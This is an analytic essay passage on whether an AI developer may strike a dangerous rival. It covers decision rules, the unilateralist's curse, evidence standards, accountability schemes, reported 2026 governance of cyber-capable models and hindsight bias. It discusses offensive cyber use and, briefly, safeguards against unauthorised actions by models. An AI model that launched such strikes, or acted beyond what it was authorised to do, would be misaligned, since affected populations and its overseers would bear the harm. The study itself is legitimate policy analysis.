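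*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) expresses this attitude in a formula for a competitor's expected payoff, −*p*<sub>c</sub> + *p*<sub>w</sub>π, where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the chance of catastrophe, *p*<sub>w</sub> is the chance of winning safely, and π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe. On Compton's view, π is zero, so no prospect of victory justifies any extra risk of extinction. A developer that expects its rival to cause extinction can't apply this rule, because holding back risks extinction too.

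Under a more useful worst-case rule, the developer considers a range of probabilities and chooses the option with the lower risk in the worst case. If *q* could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent, the worst-case risk is 13 percent with a strike and 15 percent with the alternative, so the rule favors a strike even if the developer's best guess for *q* is 10 percent. But if the strike's own risk could also be as high as 6 percent, the worst-case risk with a strike rises to 16 percent and the rule favors the alternative. The result depends on which risks the developer is unsure about, and a developer who wants to strike will find it easier to imagine the worst about the rival.

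The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the example above, the rival is either harmless or carries a 40 percent risk. If it is harmless, a strike adds 3 percentage points of risk without any benefit. If it is dangerous, the alternative leaves 5 points more risk than a strike, and doing nothing leaves 21 points more. The rule therefore favors striking. It would still do so if the rival were 99 percent likely to be harmless, although a strike would then raise the total risk from 0.4 percent to about 3.2 percent.

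Precautionary rules give special weight to irreversible harm. A strict version forbids any action that might cause such harm, which rules out first use and leaves the alternative. This is the right answer when *q* is 10 percent. But if *q* were 40 percent and there were no alternative, a developer following the same rule would accept a 40 percent risk to avoid causing a 19 percent risk. A milder version favors reversible steps while more evidence is on the way, which leads to much the same choices as considering the value of waiting. The milder version is more sensible, but it doesn't help once the last chance to act has come.

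### The unilateralist's curse

A sound rule can still produce bad results when several developers apply it separately. Imagine that five developers could each attack the rival in the example. The true value of *q* is 10 percent, so none of them should strike, and all five care only about the common good. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting *q* above 15 percent. The chance that at least one of them attacks is

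*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%

With 20 developers it would be 88 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. In the same way, the developer that attacks is the one with the most extreme estimate, so it can attack because it is more mistaken than the others, even if it isn't reckless or selfish.

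The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same intelligence report, the chance of an attack could be closer to 10 percent, but if the report were wrong, all five would be wrong and none could correct the others.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This is hard when the evidence is secret, and people may still disagree after seeing it.

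The second is for each actor to correct its own estimate. It should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake, because its decision matters only in that case. In the paper's model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates that the benefit is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate about half a standard deviation above zero, and with four, a full standard deviation. A developer could do a rough version of this without talking to anyone. If four others could have acted and none has, it should lower its estimate of *q*, unless it knows that they are holding back for some other reason.

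The third remedy is for an actor to defer to others in its actions, even if it doesn't change its mind. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor can follow existing laws and institutions, call for a majority vote, or act only if it thinks a majority would agree. A vote would work very well in the example, because the chance that at least three of the five developers independently misjudge is only 0.9 percent, compared with 41 percent for at least one.

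A vote works only if it includes everyone who can act. In March 1939, Szilard, Teller and the physicist Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but deferred to the other two, who opposed it, and Ord cites this as an example of avoiding the unilateralist's curse. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, whom Szilard had also asked to keep quiet, published anyway. A week after the team's second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project followed.

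The same arithmetic makes cooperation more likely to fail when any one actor can block it. If five developers must all agree to a joint halt, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the halt has a 41 percent chance of failing. A defender of first use could reasonably say that the curse also makes the best alternative less reliable.

A broader objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as evidence that unilateral action has mostly been good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that other pressures to conform may have offset the curse. A leak is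 also a poor guide to an attack, because the government could have answered Ellsberg if he had been wrong.

Some unilateral acts benefit everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that if one state found a way to align AI and shared it, others would probably adopt it. Repairing widely used software is similar, so the unilateralist's curse is a much stronger argument against attacks than against repairs.

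Reducing the number of developers with dangerous capabilities from five to two could make a mistaken attack less likely but the race itself more dangerous. In Polborn's model, developers take risks because they want to win, not because they misjudge. The developer that values winning most sets the level of risk for all of them. Adding competitors makes them less reckless, because a small advantage is then less likely to decide who wins.

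### Saunders's ranking of evidence

The figure of 3 percent for the strike's own risk is only as good as the evidence behind it. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer that a system is safe, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the harm is impossible.
2. Solid theory that allows precise estimates of the risk.
3. A safety case, meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
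4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous capabilities and fail.
5. Tests that show danger, followed by a fix based on a deep understanding of the cause.
6. Tests that show danger, followed by a patch for that particular behaviour.
7. An argument in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or guesswork after limited experience with the system.

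He thinks the first is impossible for AI and the second probably is too. He considers the sixth unacceptably dangerous when a catastrophe is possible, because a developer that doesn't understand one problem can't know how many similar ones remain.

A secret plan for a first strike would usually rank at level eight. Tests on a simulated network could improve the evidence about the AI, but not the evidence about whether a foreign government would retaliate. The ranking also covers only the danger from the developer's own system. A developer that wants to strike needs equally good evidence that its rival is dangerous, and Saunders asks for similar rigour about costs and benefits.

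He suggests that benefits should be perhaps ten times the costs. In the example, first use removes 6 points of risk and adds 3, a ratio of only two to one. If *q* were 50 percent, the ratio would reach ten to one compared with doing nothing. But compared with the alternative, first use would prevent only 20 extra points of risk even if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe. That is less than seven times the 3 points it adds, so first use could never reach ten to one on this comparison.

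The margin allows for errors that all favour the same conclusion. If a developer overestimates the benefits of a strike by a factor of three and underestimates its costs by a factor of three, an apparent benefit-to-cost ratio of ten to one is really about 1.1 to one, which Saunders explicitly says isn't enough. Errors of this size are easy to imagine in a company that has spent years building the capability.

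The objection is that the margin holds inaction to a lower standard than action. In the earlier case where *q* is 40 percent and there is no alternative, a strike would remove 24 points of risk and add 3. That ratio of eight to one falls short of the margin, so a developer that followed the margin would do nothing. It would accept a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when a strike would have reduced it to 19 percent.

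The arithmetic behind this objection is right. Someone who trusts the estimates should choose the lower risk, and a fixed margin only makes sense as protection against unreliable estimates. The margin could shrink as the evidence improves, perhaps to two or three if independent experts had checked both the threat and the strike. The decision to do nothing should also come with a written estimate of what the rival might do, so that others can check it.

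### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project had unusually good evidence on one question of this kind. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create heat unprecedented on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and causing more fusion until the reaction spread across the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, his superior. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and further work convinced Teller too.

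The physicists had to compare how fast heated air produces energy with how fast it loses it, because a reaction can spread only if each region it heats produces more than it loses. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Where they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example by exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei react. The losses were still greater than the gains. The report's summary, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that reaching the necessary temperature would take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering.

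This is close to the second level of Saunders's ranking. He could imagine accepting the test on that evidence, but thinks a one in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. The 3 percent risk in the worked example is 30 times as large.

Compton is often quoted as setting a precise limit. In a published interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no basis for the number. The 1946 report gives no probability and no means of calculating one. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through a colleague, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and called it "far, far too large". Even with good evidence, people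 can arrive at a bad number if they want a probability that the evidence doesn't provide.

The argument could also have contained a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is the risk assuming the argument is sound. If a calculation gives a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

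American bomb designers later made such a mistake. Their 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded about three times the five megatons they expected, because a form of lithium they had thought inert contributed most of the energy. Ord notes that they had spent much longer on this calculation and knew more about fusion by then. He is therefore less sure than most people that the project handled the ignition risk well. Wartime secrecy had ruled out external review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want the bomb to be safe to test.

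The same correction can change the worked example. Suppose the developer puts the strike's own risk at 3 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that its analysis is wrong, in which case the risk is 30 percent. The corrected risk is 5.7 percent. At *q* = 10%, first use would leave a total risk of 9.7 percent, barely better than doing nothing. First use would beat the alternative only if *q* were above 28.5 percent.

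A developer also can't protect itself from error the way the physicists did. They could exaggerate every danger because all the dangers were reasons not to test the bomb, and the test still looked safe. If a developer exaggerates the danger from its rival, a strike looks better, but if it exaggerates the danger of the strike, the strike looks worse, so no set of assumptions is cautious about both. A rival, unlike nitrogen, might also change its behaviour if it learns that someone is studying it.

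Some of the remedies would still apply. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to repeat the analysis without seeing the original. Kent wants people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone has an experiment to defend. He cites physicists who assessed a particle collider in 1999 and initially wrote that a one in 10,000 bound on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, that bound allowed for 600,000 expected deaths. The physicists removed the remark after Kent objected.

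## Who may make the decision

A developer that has estimated every risk correctly still has to explain why it should be the one to act. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient, but still needs the patient's consent. First use puts many people at risk, and most of them will never have heard of the developer's risk estimates.

### What a good calculation leaves out

The people doing the calculation usually have something to gain. A successful strike could make a company's leaders richer or more powerful, so Saunders wouldn't leave the decision to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgment of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about what could go wrong. But they know the system best, so a developer should hear their evidence without giving them the final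 vote.

Most of the risk also falls on other people. A company with 5,000 employees makes up less than a millionth of the world's population, so if its strike led to a global catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be outsiders. Some of them might have agreed to the strike, since it could protect them too. But people in a country allied with neither side might care little about who wins and could still die in the war. Saunders thinks the decision should ideally involve people outside the United States and an attempt to measure public opinion, since a government may not represent the public on a question the public has never debated.

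Accountability also matters, because people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to recheck their estimates. People harmed by an ordinary business can sue it, but a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, and a developer with a decisive strategic advantage might be too powerful for anyone to hold accountable. The leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it secret from most of Congress and shut out the scientists who objected. Groves responded to Szilard's petition by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

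Someone who sees a child drowning should jump in without taking a vote, since he risks only his own life. A defender of first use could argue that a developer attempting a rescue needs no permission either. But if the rescuer could reach the child only by breaking a dam above a village, he would need more than his own confidence that the village would survive. Repairing software is mostly like jumping in, but a destructive strike is more like breaking the dam because it could endanger other people.

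### When there is no time to ask

The best objection to wide consultation is that it takes time and warns the rival. If a dangerous system is due to start running tonight, the developer can't wait for a parliamentary debate, and a public debate would tell the rival what to protect. Saunders accepts some secrecy but would set an extremely high bar for keeping a project secret from the legislature. He treats serious doubt about whether the legislature would approve as a reason to inform it.

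A short deadline rules out only some kinds of consultation. A developer with three hours could still phone a few outsiders who had agreed to be on call. Secrecy also allows some disclosure, because a developer can hide its target and still publish the rules it would use to choose one.

States can also give some consent in advance. Political theorists have proposed that a state could specify who may intervene on its territory and what would trigger the intervention. A country that hosts large data centres could agree, for example, that a particular foreign agency may shut one down if an AI system there escapes its operators' control. This would save time in an accident, but it wouldn't help against a hostile rival, which would not agree to it.

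Both excuses also become much weaker once the strike is over, because the deadline has passed and the target knows that someone attacked it. The attacker may still need to protect its methods and informants, but it has much less reason to refuse an independent review.

### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

A review of this kind is central to a scheme that the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed for preventive war. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, start from the basic human rights of everyone, not only the citizens of the state that feels threatened. They think preventive force can be justified, but only under rules that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks without making inaction too dangerous. The scheme works roughly like this:

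1. A state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review by an impartial body.
3. After the attack, the reviewers examine whether each side's statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. If the attack was unjustified, the attacker faces sanctions. If it was justified, the states that opposed it do.
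5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own procedures for accountability before and after.

Penalising both sides is the most original part. Expecting a review gives an attacker a reason not to exaggerate the threat and gives other states a reason not to object merely because it is convenient. According to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018), states that refused to help with a justified war might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for keeping the peace.

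Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that a powerful state might refuse to pay. They suggest that it put money into escrow before it attacks. The United States and Iran used escrow in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto findings against itself. To prevent this, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that nine members could carry them and none could veto them. Under Article 51, by contrast, a state that uses force reports on itself and faces no stated consequences if the report is bad.

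Had the scheme applied to the invasion of Iraq, the United States would have had to stake money on its claims about Iraqi weapons. Nine months after the invasion, it still hadn't shown that there were any. Getting approval can also save money. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80 percent of the cost in Iraq.

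Critics doubt that such rules would restrain anyone. Banta reports Luban's worry that a general permission for preventive war would license too many wars, although Luban liked the emphasis on institutions and objected mainly that the proposed institutions don't exist. Others think only something close to a world government could bind powerful states. Buchanan replies that states contemplating preventive force need credibility and allies, so they have an incentive to submit to review. That is plausible for most wars, but a state that expects a decisive strategic advantage may think it will soon no longer need credibility or allies.

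The democratic coalition is a particular problem for AI because it would bypass the Security Council veto. Buchanan and Keohane cite a comparison between the veto and a fuse in an electrical circuit, since it is safer if the Council can't act when the great powers sharply disagree. A dispute between the United States and China over AI is exactly the kind of disagreement in which the veto should block action.

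Banta's own objection is about the aftermath. He imagines the Iraq war under this kind of scheme and concludes that the new institutions wouldn't have prevented enough of the harm that followed. This objection is weaker against a strike on a data centre, which needn't involve an occupation, though it is stronger if the attacker has to stop the rival from rebuilding.

### An equivalent for AI

AI-enabled attacks are likely to be faster and more secret than a conventional war, so Buchanan and Keohane's later work on drone strikes is in some ways a closer model. *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* sketches an informal arrangement that includes states, other organisations and an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate and publicise abuses. Each state would specify its procedures for deciding on strikes in advance, and would publicly justify specific strikes afterward. This arrangement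 could start sooner because it doesn't require the Security Council to approve every attack, but it also does less to stop a bad attack.

Combining the two schemes would give something like this for AI:

| Requirement | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with a diverse group | The developer and its government accept the rules before any crisis, along with several other states, some of them not allies | Governments may not want foreigners involved |
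| Evidence beforehand | A written case goes to a standing panel with security clearance and no stake in the company | The panel may have only hours to answer |
| Impartial review afterward | Investigators get the intelligence reports and a complete record of what the AI did | The strike may destroy evidence about the rival |
| Penalties for the attacker | The developer loses money held in escrow and its access to computing power | No company could pay for a war |
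| Penalties for opponents | States that wrongly blocked action help pay for the damage | It may never be clear that they were wrong |

In Iraq, investigators could search for weapons that were supposed to exist already, but no one can test a forecast about an AI system that a strike has destroyed. Penalising opponents for a wrong forecast would be unfair and might frighten people with good objections into silence. It would be better to penalise either side for lying or hiding evidence, because investigators can establish that more easily.

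The attacker also must not be able to cancel its own punishment after it wins, so the power to punish it must belong to someone it doesn't control, such as a country that hosts its AI chips. None of these arrangements currently exist for AI.

### OpenAI and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's decisions about its "Critical" risk level are the best-documented example of an AI company handling such questions, although they concern releasing a model, not carrying out an attack. An early draft of its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous they are, described Critical cyber capability as the ability to find and carry out complete attacks on all software. Saunders recalls that the draft did not rule out releasing such a system. When the executive asked about ever deploying one, he and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release High or Critical systems unless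 it could first reduce the risk.

Saunders gives OpenAI some credit for making the commitment, but he was uneasy about who would apply it. The chief executive was the main decision-maker and could override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advised on the risk. It wasn't clear whether anyone outside the company would have a role.

Departing staff also had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing millions of dollars in shares. Saunders points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop them telling the public or the government. OpenAI took steps to undo these arrangements after they became public. This account comes from a former employee who had lost trust in the company. The executive's question was fair, since a very dangerous system might also prevent a disaster, but a company with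 a product to sell would be the one answering it.

Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had adopted by April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a High-capability model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

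GPT-6 Astra tested these rules in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. The company had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. Eleven days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

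After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company released Astra with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning.

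According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the release came with extra safeguards designed to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI accepted that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

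OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, also includes outside evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Finding problems does not give an evaluator the power to stop a release. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

OpenAI deserves credit for announcing a rating that was bad publicity and for restricting a product it could have sold more freely. Rewriting the framework may also have been sensible, since OpenAI had never seen a model like Astra when it wrote the original. But a company that can change its rules while applying them has only promised to follow its current judgement. Such a promise may be tolerable for a release, which the company can partly reverse, but it would be a poor basis for authorising an attack.

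In the United States, a company can't lawfully authorise breaking into other people's computers, because that is a crime. The law makes an exception for authorised intelligence work, so the most realistic route to first use is through a government.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA

Anthropic may already have taken that route. It had announced Mythos Preview as a model for defenders, but in June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, though it was unclear whether they took part in live operations. The summary adds that the NSA could use Mythos to break into networks in China or Iran. Semafor also relayed the Financial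 Times report, but neither summary names an official who confirmed it.

Reports of the NSA's access had begun in April. Katz (2026), in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, relays an Axios report in which two unnamed sources said the agency was using Mythos Preview. Its purpose in using the model wasn't clear at the time. The NSA didn't respond to Axios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

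The NSA got the model while its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses. TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* lists them as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told its contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in early March.

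The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives, and an army can't plan around a supplier that might refuse during a war. Some officials said Anthropic had shown it couldn't be relied on, which the company denied. Still, a power to refuse is much less dangerous than a power to attack. If a company and a government must both agree to a strike, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad one, both will approve it only 1 percent of the time. But if each also has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a justified strike, 19 percent of justified strikes won't happen.

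Their mistakes probably aren't independent, though. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to agree with the government, and the government may rely on the company's own account of what its model can do.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved Anthropic's continued supply of Claude to the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays a New York Times report from May. The agency lacked enough new chips to run other companies' latest models, while Mythos worked on older ones. The contract then under negotiation reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for deals with other companies.

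If these reports are right, Anthropic negotiated limits on what the NSA could do to Americans, but the reported terms include no similar protection for people in China or Iran whose networks the agency might attack. The accounts also don't describe any wider approval. The Decoder's report mentions Congress only because Congress had to approve $9 billion for new chips. The public learned from a newspaper about what may have been the first use of a capability that earlier models lacked.

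The White House could also take the capability away. In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's newer model. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, California Telegraph's reprint of RT's summary of a New York Times report, says the agency had been using Mythos 5 to find software weaknesses and lost access after the June export restrictions. A few executive branch officials had thus both permitted this handover and restricted it.

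Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An external auditor would still be better than a company judging itself, especially if the auditor could examine proposed uses of a model as well as its safeguards.

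### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most in a dispute over first use, have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed a plan for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. After they met again in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

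The Chinese readout was vaguer about the arrangements but added that AI "must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares this with a 2024 agreement between the two countries to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It describes the new measures as confidence-building, not arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and don't limit what either country may build.

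An incident channel could still prevent a war. If AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, American officials could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But they would first have to find out themselves, and that took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack. China would also have to believe them. Trump made clear that he wanted limited openness. He said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

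The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

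No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by late November neither side had explained how it would work. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and another time only to major operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

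Even a precise rule of this kind would mainly prevent attacks that nobody had ordered. Such a rule is worth having after the incidents of 2026, but it doesn't settle who may order an attack or whom they must consult. An NSA officer who used Mythos to break into a Chinese network would comply with it even if nobody outside the agency had approved.

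## Judging the decision afterwards

If a developer strikes a rival and no catastrophe follows, its supporters will say that the strike prevented one, and its critics will say that none was coming. Both claims fit the outcome, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike to determine which is right.

### What a quiet result shows

In the earlier example, a rival is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. A strike removes 60 percent of that risk and adds a 3 percent risk of its own. After a strike, the chance of no catastrophe is 97 percent if the rival was harmless and 81 percent if it was dangerous. An observer who sees no catastrophe should therefore lower the probability that the rival was dangerous only from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

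If the developer had held back and nothing had happened, the observer should have lowered the estimate to 37.5 percent. The more effective a strike is, the less an observer can learn from its success about whether it was needed. If the strike had removed all of the rival's risk, the observer would have learned nothing about the rival from a quiet result.

Success is also weak evidence that the strike was safe. If ten developers each took an independent 3 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 74 percent chance that none of them caused one, in which case all ten could say that events had proved them right.

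An attacker may later obtain much more useful evidence by capturing the rival's files or interviewing its engineers. This evidence can show whether the rival was planning anything dangerous, but a cyberattack that wipes the rival's servers may destroy those files.

### Outcome bias

People tend to give results too much weight when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Seven of the eight students asked about it said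 that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so another experiment used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

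In the last experiment, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards for them. A red card won money. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. Yet after a win, 13 of the 14 students who changed their minds about the chooser became more willing to trust them. After a loss, 12 of the 15 who changed their minds became less willing. A government that gave a developer more freedom because its first strike had gone well could be making the same mistake.

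The main result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) presented the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated successes higher, 1.71 against 0.96. The study used a single medical case, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be in judgements about war. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so telling people to ignore it may not persuade them.

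People who judge a decision by its outcome aren't always wrong. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide them. A secret first strike fits that description. If a developer says it had proof of a rival's plans and no proof ever turns up, outsiders can reasonably conclude its evidence was weak. The developer could help them rely less on the outcome by showing them what it knew.

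### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome can also change how likely it seems to have been. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible endings. A group who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average chance of 34 percent, compared with 57 percent in a group who had read that the British won.

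Fischhoff repeated this with other events and with false endings. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Which facts they considered important also depended on the ending they believed. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution.

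In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told it. In the third experiment, students tried to guess the answers of uninformed students, and their guesses for the reported ending were 8.7 points too high.

In another study Fischhoff describes in the same paper, people estimated the probabilities of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred. An official who honestly remembers seeing a threat coming may therefore be wrong about what he thought at the time.

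Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found the bias among 890 participants. FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gives the average effect as 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. FORRT lists a second failed replication, but describes the two so similarly that they may rely on the same data.

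*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a review of 122 studies, found a small overall effect that depended partly on how familiar people were with the task. The bias is probably real, but smaller and less universal than the 1975 experiments suggest. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes it to people not realising how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world, so asking the reviewers of a first strike to be careful may not be enough.

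### Rules for imagining the alternative

Judging a past decision means comparing it with something that didn't happen, and people can easily invent an alternative that suits them. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for doing this well:

1. *Clarity.* Say exactly what changes and what supposedly follows from it.
2. *Logical consistency.* The steps linking the change to the result must fit with one another and with the change itself.
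3. *Minimal rewriting.* Change as few known historical facts as possible.
4. *Theoretical consistency.* Rely on well-supported theories of how people and states behave.
5. *Statistical consistency.* Rely on well-supported patterns in similar cases.
6. *Projectability.* If the reasoning is right, it should imply other things that one can check.

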